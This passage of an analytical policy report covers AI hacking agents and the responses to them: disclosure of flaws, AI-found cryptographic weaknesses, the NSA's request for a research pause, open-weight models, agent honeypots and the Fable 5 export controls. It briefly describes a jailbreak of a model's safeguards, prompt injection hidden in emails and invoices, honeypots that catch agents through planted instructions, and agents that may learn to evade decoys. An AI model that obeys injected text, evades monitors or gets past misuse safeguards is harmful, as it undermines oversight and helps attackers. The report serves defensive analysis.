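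A late ban can still protect later victims. If the extortionist's 17 victims had been spread evenly over 30 days, a ban after ten days would have spared about 11 of them. Anthropic describes a similar aim. It thinks no company can rule out universal jailbreaks, so it wants to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

Investigations also improve the other layers. When staff find a new kind of misuse, Anthropic can change the model's training or its classifiers, which protects people from other attackers who try the same thing. These changes may be more useful than the ban, especially if the banned user moves to another service.

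There is much less public evidence of early detection than of misuse. Anthropic banned the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, but the number of bans doesn't show how many attacks the company stopped before a break-in. In the espionage case, the group got into only a few of its roughly 30 targets. Monitoring or the targets' own defenses may have protected the others.

More useful figures would be the time between an attacker's first harmful request and the ban, and the number of organizations warned before they lost data. Monitoring could prevent many break-ins if the typical delay is two hours, but with a delay of two weeks it would mainly limit how many victims each attacker can reach.

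## What should happen to the flaws that AI finds?

Closing an attacker's account doesn't remove the flaw the attacker was using, so another attacker can still find it. Usually only the software's maker can fix the flaw, so whoever discovers it has to decide whom to tell and when. Most security researchers practice coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker privately and publishing only after a fix or a deadline.

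### From private report to publication

Suppose a researcher finds the missing check in the hospital's patient portal, and the portal's maker has sold the same software to 300 other hospitals. The researcher confirms the flaw on a test account and sends the maker a private report with enough detail to reproduce it. The maker's engineers reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, and write and test a patch. The maker releases the patch with a notice that explains why hospitals should install it. The researcher often waits a few weeks before publishing the technical details, so that hospitals have time to install the patch.

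If other companies use the same faulty code, a coordinator such as CISA can help them release their patches on the same day. Otherwise attackers would learn from the first patch how to break into the other products. In July 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies published guidance on setting up a disclosure program.

Deadlines exist because makers can be slow to fix flaws. A fix costs money, and customers may never learn that the maker delayed it. Before deadlines were common, some companies ignored reports for months or threatened to sue the researcher. Project Zero, a team Google founded in 2014 to search for zero-days, made 90 days the best-known limit. That number is only a convention, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled such reports for decades, normally allows 45 days.

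Publishing too early gives attackers instructions before anyone has a patch. Publishing too late helps attackers who already know about the flaw, because users don't know to take precautions such as disconnecting the vulnerable system. Which mistake is worse depends largely on how likely an attacker is to find the same flaw independently. With invented monthly rates, the chance grows like this:

| Chance per month that an attacker finds the flaw | Within 3 months | Within 12 months |
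|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 11% |
| 10% | 27% | 72% |

AI probably raises the monthly rate at which flaws are rediscovered, judging by the duplicate reports Rescorla describes. Releasing a patch without explaining it also no longer does much to hide the flaw, because the system Google exposed in November identifies flaws by comparing code before and after a patch.

### Thousands of reports at once

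AI makes long delays riskier, but it also gives software makers much more to fix, which is a reason to allow them more time. In October 2025, Google said that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. OpenAI said the same month that ten flaws found by its Aardvark agent had been listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Between April and July 2026, the Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities. These figures count different things (fixes, catalogue entries and confirmed findings), so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate, but the last is far larger than the other two.

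Fixes have come more slowly. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. That was partly because Anthropic had found them so recently, and Mosk later saw no slowdown in the Glasswing firms' fixes for reported flaws. But those firms are rich and have security staff. If checking each of the 129,000 vulnerabilities took two hours, it would occupy about 129 people for a year before anyone wrote a patch.

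Volunteers who maintain open-source software have much less time. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In July 2025 he wrote that only about 5% of that year's security reports described real vulnerabilities, and that about 20% looked like worthless AI output. Each report occupied three or four of the team's seven members for between half an hour and three hours. Early in 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

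Better models should produce fewer false reports, but a correct report makes more work than a false one because somebody has to fix the flaw. Agents also find old patches that need more work. Mayoral-Vilches cites a test in which agents succeeded on only about 20% of 1,507 vulnerabilities but still found 34 zero-days and 18 incomplete patches.

A fixed deadline for publishing flaws can do harm when AI finds them faster than maintainers can fix them. Suppose a volunteer project can fix five flaws a week and receives 200 valid reports on the same day. After 90 days it will have fixed about 64. If the finder publishes the rest on schedule, attackers get 136 flaws with no patch. The finder could instead send five reports a week, but the last ones would wait about 40 weeks, and attackers could steal the list of unfixed flaws in the meantime. Sending a tested patch with each report would be better.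 If the volunteers can review 20 patches a week, they will finish in ten weeks.

### The AI companies' own policies

Google gives software makers 90 days to fix flaws found by Project Zero or its Big Sleep agent. If the maker meets the deadline, Google waits another 30 days before publishing the details. In July 2025 it also began naming the maker and product within about a week of reporting each flaw. This lets users know that a fix should be coming and puts some pressure on the maker, while attackers learn little more than where to look. That hint is more useful to attackers now than it was in 2025, because an agent can search a whole program cheaply.

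Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would publish details of flaws that Mythos Preview found within 135 days of reporting them. OpenAI's policy, from June 2025, sets no fixed deadline by default. OpenAI expected AI to find more complex flaws, which would take longer to fix.

OpenAI's approach is easier on volunteers, but it gives up the main way to pressure a large company that has the staff to fix a flaw but doesn't want to. The deadline could depend on who receives the report. A company with paid security engineers could get 90 days or less, while a volunteer project could get more time, or help meeting the deadline.

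These policies also cover only the flaws that the AI companies find themselves. A customer who uses the same model to find a flaw can follow different rules, or none.

### Telling a government

Some laws require makers to tell a government about flaws, while the US process concerns flaws that the government already has.

| Rule | Who it applies to | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
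| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of products with digital elements | Reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a flaw | The maker reports to national and EU cybersecurity authorities |
| China's 2021 vulnerability rules | Makers of network products | Learning that a flaw exists | The maker reports to the industry ministry within two days |
| US Vulnerabilities Equities Process | US government agencies | An agency obtaining a flaw that isn't public | Officials decide whether to disclose it or keep it |

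The reporting duty in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act took effect on September 11, 2026, and most of the act's other requirements follow on December 11, 2027. When a maker learns that attackers are using a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Mayoral-Vilches notes that makers generally don't have to report a newly found flaw. Most of the flaws that AI finds in bulk therefore fall outside the duty unless an attacker uses them.

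China's rules apply whether or not anyone has exploited the flaw. They also restrict publishing a flaw before a patch exists, and they ban makers and researchers from sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreign organizations other than the product's maker.

A duty like China's can supply a state with exploits. If the maker reports a flaw after two days and needs 90 days to fix it, officials know about an unpatched flaw for 88 days. An intelligence service that sees the report can write an exploit without having to find the flaw itself. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, concluded in 2023 that reports made under these rules reach the Ministry of State Security, which runs many of China's hacking operations. AI would increase this supply, because makers that search their own code with agents would have more flaws to report, and officials could use agents to pick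 out the ones worth exploiting.

Europe's version carries less of this risk because at least one attacker already knows about any flaw that makers must report. Still, in October 2023 more than 50 security experts warned that the draft law would give many government agencies a live list of unpatched flaws, which they could misuse or lose to thieves. The final law lets national authorities delay sharing a report on security grounds.

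In the US process, officials from several agencies weigh a flaw's value for spying against the danger to the public. The government reported that it disclosed 39 vulnerabilities through this process in fiscal year 2023, but it didn't say how many it had kept secret. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) argues that the process favors secrecy and that people outside the security agencies should take part in the decisions. Soghoian recalls the Heartbleed bug of 2014, which let attackers read passwords and keys from servers' memory. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known of the bug for at least two years and used it. The NSA denied this, and outsiders still can't check who was right.

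### Do AI agents break the Cyber Resilience Act?

In *Certifying Ghosts*, Mayoral-Vilches argues that agents have already undermined the EU's law. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022, about ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The law doesn't demand flawless products. It requires makers to assess risks, fix flaws and supply updates, and to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. According to Mayoral-Vilches, this makes sense only under four assumptions:

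- Finding vulnerabilities takes scarce human skill.
- A maker can know which exploitable flaws a product has when it goes on sale.
- Exploitation is rare and visible enough to be worth reporting.
- Makers can fix flaws before attackers use them.

Mayoral-Vilches thinks the law can still work when hacking skill is no longer scarce, since makers can respond to a flood of reports by fixing the most dangerous flaws first and documenting why, but argues that the other three assumptions have failed. Suppose a security camera passes its assessment, and a week later an agent finds a way into it for about $100. The camera hasn't changed, so nothing triggers a new assessment, and it keeps its certificate even though anyone with a similar agent can now break in.

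This is a real gap, but AI didn't create it. Researchers have always found flaws in products after they went on sale, so the law requires makers to keep testing their products and supplying fixes throughout a support period. The certificate would mislead only buyers who took it as a promise about the future, though some surely will. Agents mainly shorten the time before it misleads them.

The claim about exploitation is weaker. Mayoral-Vilches expects evidence of exploitation to be "either everywhere" or "nowhere", because agents will probe every exposed product constantly or leave too few traces. But an agent can probe a product without breaking into it. Rapid7's count of exploited serious vulnerabilities for 2025 was fewer than three a week worldwide, and authorities could handle ten times as many reports. The greater worry is that an agent that leaves few traces might leave a maker without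 reliable evidence, and so with nothing to report.

The paper bases its argument about fixing flaws in time on the fall in the median time to exploitation, but most of that fall came before capable agents existed. Even a late patch also protects every customer who hasn't been attacked yet.

Mayoral-Vilches proposes replacing the one-time certificate with continuous testing by defensive agents, under human supervision. In the paper's trial, an attacking agent achieved 79% of its objectives against an unprotected humanoid robot and 14% against a protected one. For a robotic lawn mower, the figures were 75% and 8%. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which developed the protection. The protection combined a defensive agent with a firewall and other conventional defenses, so the trial can't show how much the agent contributed. Mayoral-Vilches concedes that a defensive agent gives attackers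 another target and that continuous defense would cost makers money.

The same paper also makes a more modest recommendation, which seems easier to defend. Authorities could require a new assessment when attackers' abilities change substantially, even if the product hasn't changed. The release of a free framework like ARTEX might qualify as such a change. Mayoral-Vilches also makes testable predictions, and will have been wrong about the exploitation rule if authorities can apply it through 2028 without having to reinterpret it.

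### When the flaw is in the mathematics

Coordinated disclosure depends on somebody being able to write a patch. It works less well for cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it, because thousands of products share the same few methods. If one method is weak, all the products that use it may need a different one.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on July 28, 2026, describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The other worked against a deliberately shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected a system in use, so Anthropic could publish both without putting anyone at immediate risk.

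Checking such findings can be hard. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can verify the HAWK attack by running it for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result is harder to check because it is a subtler speed-up. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

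The findings that followed were more sensitive. On December 2 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is meant to withstand future quantum computers.

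Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and didn't name the affected methods.

Outsiders have tried to work out what the findings are. Soghoian collects the clues, including a claim by the security expert Bruce Schneier, citing a reliable source, that P-256 was "broken". P-256 is an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure that much of the internet uses for encryption and signatures. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the Financial Times was told that the findings don't compromise RSA-2048, another common standard. Both claims could be true. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies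 have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Cryptographers can also call a method "broken" when it is still safe to use this year. Breaking a curve like P-256 should take about 2^128 steps. If a hypothetical new attack needed only 2^100, cryptographers would call the curve broken, because the attack would be about 270 million times faster than expected. Yet a million computers, each completing a billion steps a second, would still need about 40 million years to finish it.

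The danger is that a second improvement could follow, and replacing the method takes years. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) gives US agencies until December 31, 2030, to remove as much of the risk from quantum computers as feasible. Counted from the date of the joint statement, that is more than 16 times as long as a 90-day deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

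An ordinary patch stops the next break-in, but migrating to a new encryption method doesn't protect messages that someone has already copied. According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later.

The government's partial disclosure is an awkward compromise because organizations know they should hurry, but not which of their systems are most at risk. Soghoian fears a rushed upgrade that takes important systems offline, and criticizes the standards agency NIST for naming no algorithms. But naming the method would show attackers where to search. Despite the secrecy, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda has already inferred a likely target from the algorithms that the NSA singled out in its guidance. A good compromise would be to name the systems to replace first but withhold how the attacks work.

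### The NSA's request

The NSA also tried to limit the research itself. The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography work and confine any further research to a small team coordinating with the NSA. A Reuters report, in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), says Google also paused. Unnamed sources told Reuters that Anthropic paused in October and Google in November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

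In their joint statement, which did not announce a pause, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Reuters' sources say the NSA is considering going further by requiring security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at significant findings. It isn't clear whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

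The best argument for a pause is that an attack can't be stolen if nobody has developed it. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials fear that China could take the companies' work and use it to break encryption. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the government is right to decide how such research happens and who sees the results.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that a method earns confidence when it survives attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She has an interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend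 on it.

The harm done by a pause depends on how soon others would make the same discoveries. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right and the gap is the same in cryptography, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. It may also have helped protect the lead if the companies spent the time on security, since a thief could erase all of it at once.

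The case against a long pause is strongest for the new methods that everyone is being told to adopt, because flaws are much easier to deal with in 2026 than after most of the internet has switched. The attack on HAWK came before anyone depended on the scheme. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), Green argues that the move to new standards is about the best time for AI to have become good at breaking cryptography. In November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind those standards, after showing it to the government and a group of outside cryptographers. The attack poses no practical threat today, but Anthropic said it lowered long-term confidence in part of that mathematics.

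A pause limited to attacks on widely used methods would therefore make more sense than one covering all cryptography, provided it ended on a set date. The companies could keep testing the replacements and share serious findings privately.

The proposed first look raises the same problem as China's reporting rule. The NSA protects American systems, but it also breaks codes, so it could gain from a weakness that everyone else needs to fix. Soghoian thinks the Vulnerabilities Equities Process probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography, which would leave no established procedure for deciding whether to tell the public. If the companies had to report to the NSA, NIST and independent cryptographers at the same time, the NSA would find it much harder to keep a weakness for its own use.

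## What can be done when no company controls the agent?

The NSA could ask AI companies to pause their cryptography research because it knew which ones to contact. When an attacker runs an open-weight model with a free framework on their own computer, no company can refuse requests, monitor them or close the account.

Other people can still hinder the attacker. Mittelsteadt and colleagues sort the options into four layers, as does the 2026 report on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents.

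| Layer | Who would act | Main cost | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay: slow the spread of dangerous models and tools | AI developers, code-sharing sites | Tighter security, and later access for defenders too | Weak |
| Defend: make systems harder to break into | Every organization with a network | Staff time and interrupted services | Good against familiar techniques |
| Detect: notice agents at work | Cloud companies, security firms, governments | For decoy systems, from a few thousand dollars to tens of millions | Promising, from small trials |
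| Disrupt: take away attackers' servers and money | Cloud and payment companies, police | Identity checks on innocent customers, long investigations | Some success, often temporary |

The report on highly autonomous agents calls its own list of measures illustrative, since many of them are untested.

### Delaying the spread

A provider can lose control of a hosted model if someone steals the weights. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American think tank, identified 38 ways to steal weights and described five levels of security, the highest meant to stop the best intelligence services. One fairly simple defense is to cap how much data can leave the data center. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and a thief can get out only 10 gigabytes a day, the theft takes 200 days, and by then the model is probably out of date.

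A cap like this doesn't protect a framework, which is small enough to copy in seconds. It also doesn't stop a competitor from training its own model on a stronger model's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, writes that federal investigators found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to do this with American models.

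Code-sharing sites can easily take tools down, but ARTEX kept spreading after its removal. Removal might work better in a tool's first days, before many people have copies. But the site would then have to judge the tool by what it could do, and a good penetration testing tool can do the same things. Removal also makes it harder for defenders to get a copy of the tool and learn to recognize it.

The best time to act is before a developer releases a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Safety training offers little protection after release. The House committees estimate that removing a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. A useful test would therefore measure what the model can do without them. If the result was worrying, the developer could offer the model only as a hosted service for a few months while defenders used it to find and fix flaws,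 then publish the weights.

Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, so restraint by American developers would achieve little on its own. In September 2026 an American AI company reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public only five months earlier. The Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, which could delay foreign attackers but presumably not Chinese ones.

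Rescorla thinks restrictions on open-weight models can't prevent misuse, because capable models are already widely available and criminals will ignore a ban. This argument is convincing for models people have already downloaded, but less so for the next one, which nobody can download until its developer publishes it. An attacker limited to last year's model also has a harder job each month, as defenders fix the flaws that model can find. But withholding a new model only delays attackers until another developer publishes something similar.

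### The case for open models

Defenders use open-weight models too. A hospital can run one on its own computers, so no AI company sees the layout of its network or its list of unpatched flaws. Nobody can cut off the hospital's access, as Anthropic did to every user of Fable 5 in June 2026. Rescorla adds that these models can be cheaper and don't tie a customer to one provider. Researchers who work out which open-weight model an attacker is using can also study that model themselves, which isn't possible with a secret one.

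A model can be untrustworthy even when it is run privately. Its developer could have trained it to write insecure code only for certain organizations, and Rescorla points out that users have no real way to check. He would like Western governments and companies to pay for trustworthy open-weight models, as they have paid for open-source software. A group of technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, argued in a letter that restrictions would harm American innovation. Some of them would also lose business, since people who run their own models need chips and servers.

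The House committees' report, published on November 20, 2026, concentrates on American companies that use Chinese models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the report's main examples as Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer service, programming and taking inventory. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare this to the spread of Huawei and ZTE equipment, which Congress eventually funded a $5 billion program to replace. They expect models to be harder to trace than equipment because anyone can rename a model and build it into another product. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

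These proposals could reduce America's dependence on China and the risk of hidden flaws, but they would do much less to stop hacking agents. If DoorDash stopped using a Chinese model, an attacker could still download it. The chairmen cite the breaches at South Korean banks as an early warning, but the attacker, who used ARTEX with a DeepSeek model, didn't need any American company to adopt DeepSeek. A strong American open-weight model would be just as available to criminals, although Congress could at least require its developer to test it before release.

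### Official advice to defenders

Most of the advice in CISA's November 30 alert is familiar. CISA advises organizations to connect fewer systems to the internet, install the most urgent patches first, use login methods that a fake website can't capture, and give each account only the access it needs. According to ThreatRoundup's *CISA* (2026), the agency also advises them to divide the network into separate parts, keep activity logs where an intruder can't alter them, watch for sudden bursts of activity, and rehearse the response to an attack. The day after the alert, the FBI's director promoted a six-step program called Countershift, which *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) describes as a way to strengthen resilience and keep essential services running.

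In its December 5 notice, the FBI advises organizations to fix the weaknesses that lie on a path to their most important systems, instead of working down a list ranked by severity. Agents are good at combining small mistakes. Suppose a forgotten test page reveals a password, the password opens a file server, and the server holds an administrator's key. A team that ranks flaws one by one might leave all three until last, but fixing any of them would block the attacker's path.

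The FBI also wants organizations to replace permanent passwords for software with short-lived ones that work only for a specific task. If an organization's own AI tools read emails or invoices from outside, a person should approve any resulting payment or change to records, because an attacker can hide instructions in the text.

The biggest change is to let software contain an attack without waiting for a person. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, explains that the system would revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines, and staff would review its decisions afterwards. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe an exercise in which an AI assistant working with human analysts cut the average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. Some intruders in 2026 gained privileged access in less than three hours, so a response within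 90 minutes might have been early enough to stop them. The 90-minute figure comes from an exercise, however, and a real system will sometimes isolate the wrong machine. An office can tolerate that mistake, but a hospital may not be able to if the machine is running a scanner, so it would need to decide in advance which systems the software may disconnect.

The older advice is well supported, since the NCSC believes good practice would have stopped nearly everything it had seen, but many organizations don't follow it. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organizations took 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Sending another alert won't help a small water company that lacks the staff to fix flaws faster.

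Cheaper security testing might help. The FBI recommends automated tests that look for routes to an administrator's account. A test by human experts can cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. In 2024 the security company XBOW reported that its AI system completed about 100 exercises in 28 minutes and matched the score of an expert with more than 20 years' experience, who took 40 hours. But XBOW sells the system, and exercises are simpler than real networks. Someone still has to fix the weaknesses that a test finds.

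### Agent honeypots

The FBI's notice lists 102 internet addresses linked to attacks, but such a list goes out of date quickly because many ARTEX consoles stay reachable for only about a week. Defenders also need ways to recognize an agent by its behavior.

One option is a honeypot, a decoy like those in Amazon's MadPot network. It has no legitimate users, so any visitor is suspicious and false alarms are rare. The idea goes back to at least 1986, when Clifford Stoll used bait to track a West German hacker at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. An agent honeypot also tests whether the visitor is an AI. Its text might contain an instruction that a language model would follow but a person would ignore, and it can check whether replies come faster than a person could type.

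Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, built one by modifying an existing decoy. By early 2026 it had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts and identified 14 possible AI agents, only three of which passed both tests. Mittelsteadt and colleagues took this to mean that hacking agents weren't yet a significant force, but noted that the decoy mostly attracted indiscriminate scans of low-value targets. The result also predates ARTEX. Amazon learned far more about actual attackers when ARTEX agents sent their working memory to its decoys.

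Decoys inside a company's network may be more useful than those on the open internet, because agents search so thoroughly. If five of the 100 machines on a network are decoys, an intruder who tries ten at random has a 42% chance of touching at least one decoy, and one who tries 50 has a 97% chance. An agent with a specific target would be less likely to touch a decoy than these figures suggest, but it would have to give up some of the thoroughness that makes agents effective.

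Several groups could run agent honeypots, and they would learn different things:

- Cloud companies can run decoys on a large scale and make them look like real servers. They could estimate how common agents are and which models and frameworks attackers use.
- AI companies can plant fake model files on their own networks, which would reveal a thief or one of their own agents going where it shouldn't.
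- Operators of power and water systems control the networks where industrial decoys need to sit, but often can't build the decoys themselves.
- Intelligence agencies have the money and analysts for large networks of decoys, though they may not share what they find.

In the best case, a decoy could get an agent to reveal its operator's instructions. Long pauses before important steps could also suggest that a person is approving them. This evidence would help determine how autonomous these attacks are.

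A simple, ready-made agent honeypot costs a few thousand dollars, while a realistic network of them for a large enterprise can cost tens of millions. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that organizations already running honeypots add basic tests for AI. This seems the obvious first step, because even a rough count of agents would be better than the information the public has now.

It is unclear whether the tests will keep working. Researchers have hardly tried them against advanced agents that look for decoys or imitate people. In one large study, all 120 professional testers interacted with decoys, including those who had been warned. Agents may soon be better at avoiding them. A human hacker who learns to spot a decoy may tell a few friends, but once someone adds the same check to a popular framework, everyone who uses the framework has it. An attacker who recognizes a decoy can also feed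 it false information.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues also propose digital identifiers for legitimate agents that deal with critical infrastructure. Attackers wouldn't register, but their agents would stand out if most legitimate ones carried identifiers. Few do today, so a missing identifier doesn't indicate an attacker. They also propose an international exchange where AI and cloud companies would pool warnings about attackers who divide their work among several providers. They model it on the Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to fight scams. That exchange has grown from 40 million shared signals to more than 700 million, though this growth doesn't show how many scams it has prevented.

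### Cutting off servers and money

An agent that no AI company controls still needs a computer. Many attackers rent one from a cloud company, which can shut it down. Cloud companies mostly check whether a customer can pay, and they ask business accounts for some extra company details. Under stricter rules, they would have to require proof of identity, as banks do. Payment companies could also require it for AI agents that move large sums or turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money.

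These checks would work best against someone who rents expensive GPUs to run a large open-weight model. They would be less effective against a typical ARTEX user, who relies on a hosted model and needs only a small server.

The main objection to identity checks is privacy. A rule for everyone who rents a server would also cover journalists, dissidents and people who don't want another company to store their passport. Thieves could steal the collected documents and use them to pass another company's checks. Limiting the rule to customers who rent many GPUs would spare most people and still cover the attackers most likely to need that many.

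Evasion is just as serious a problem. Criminals can use stolen accounts, set up front companies or go to a provider in a country with no such rule. A state can buy its own hardware. As smaller models improve, more attackers will be able to avoid renting GPUs. Identity checks are therefore likely to stop careless criminals and slow some others, as they do in banking.

Police can also seize servers or order companies to disconnect them. American authorities have used search warrants to remove malware from hundreds of victims' computers. The best precedent for acting against a free hacking framework is the operation against Cobalt Strike, a commercial penetration testing tool that criminals widely pirate. In June 2024 police in several countries, working with the tool's maker and other companies, gave hosting providers a list of 690 internet addresses linked to illegal copies. Within a week,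 the providers had taken down 593 of those addresses.

The same operation would have a much shorter effect on ARTEX. After the code was removed, 900 to 1,300 new consoles appeared each week, and at that rate users could replace 593 of them in three to five days. Police would have to repeat the operation constantly, and they would first have to separate attackers' consoles from those of researchers and professional testers. Seizing a few servers that control large campaigns, like the one Vapor Panda left open, would probably achieve more than trying to remove every copy. Even then, police would need help from the country where the server is, and some governments are running these campaigns themselves.

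## What have governments done, and what do they propose?

Governments make rules for AI hacking agents, defend their own networks against them, and use them to attack other people's networks. One agency may want to restrict a model, while another wants defenders to have it and a third wants to use it for spying.

These roles conflicted several times in the United States in 2026. In February the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the company had refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, that made it possible to use their AI in classified systems. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* cites reports from June that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive operations. That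 month, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models.

In August a presidential memorandum ordered a program that lets private companies, under government control, hack foreign criminal groups. Officials are to presume that a group is a legitimate target unless intelligence clearly ties it to a foreign government. The exemption covers only groups that belong to a government or work wholly under its direction. A Chinese state contractor that also hacks for its own profit, such as APT41, might therefore be a permitted target, and China could treat an attack on it as an attack on the state.

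Just Security notes that the memorandum does not rule out AI agents. Just Security recommends testing agents on realistic ranges before using them, building in a way to shut them down, keeping logs that nobody can alter, and telling Congress when an agent exceeds its limits. These precautions seem like a minimum after the break-in at Hugging Face.

### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials that Thursday night about its own researchers' jailbreak. At least five other companies called. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday, the government cited a national security threat and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic left both running.

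At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off all users.

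Most of the government's reasons came from unnamed officials. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the administration reasoned that if American researchers could get past Fable's safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. One official told Axios that other companies' models weren't a comparable threat because none surpassed Mythos. The official said the government needed to make sure its own defenses were ready before anyone released a model that strong. Another person familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the jailbreak as an isolated problem instead of fixing it or pausing access.

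Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. The company had reviewed a demonstration and found that other public models could discover the same minor flaws. It argued that nobody can yet make a model impossible to jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow bypasses would stop nearly all new releases if the rule applied to everyone. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

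Many security experts also objected. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and nearly 150 people signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that OpenAI's models, older Anthropic models and some Chinese models could do what Amazon had reported. Stamos separately told Axios that Fable couldn't search for security flaws across the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he says that only the restricted Mythos models could turn such findings into fully autonomous attacks.

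Most of the signatories hadn't read Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs the vulnerability-management company Luta Security, had read it because Anthropic sent her a copy, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Through several manual steps, they got the model to repair code and write scripts to test the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and argues that no developer could remove the ability without making its model worse at fixing software.

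The critics were probably right about this bypass. Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer and had an obvious interest in the outcome, but its later tests also showed that weaker models could do the same work. The government has a stronger argument for caution, because on Friday morning officials couldn't be sure the bypass was minor, and waiting might have been dangerous if it wasn't. But an export control was a strange response to an emergency, because it would still have left the model available to American criminals if Anthropic had been able to tell Americans from foreigners.

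### How the models came back

On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a license to an approved list of organizations. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes them as American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Four days later, the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1 with a stricter misuse classifier.

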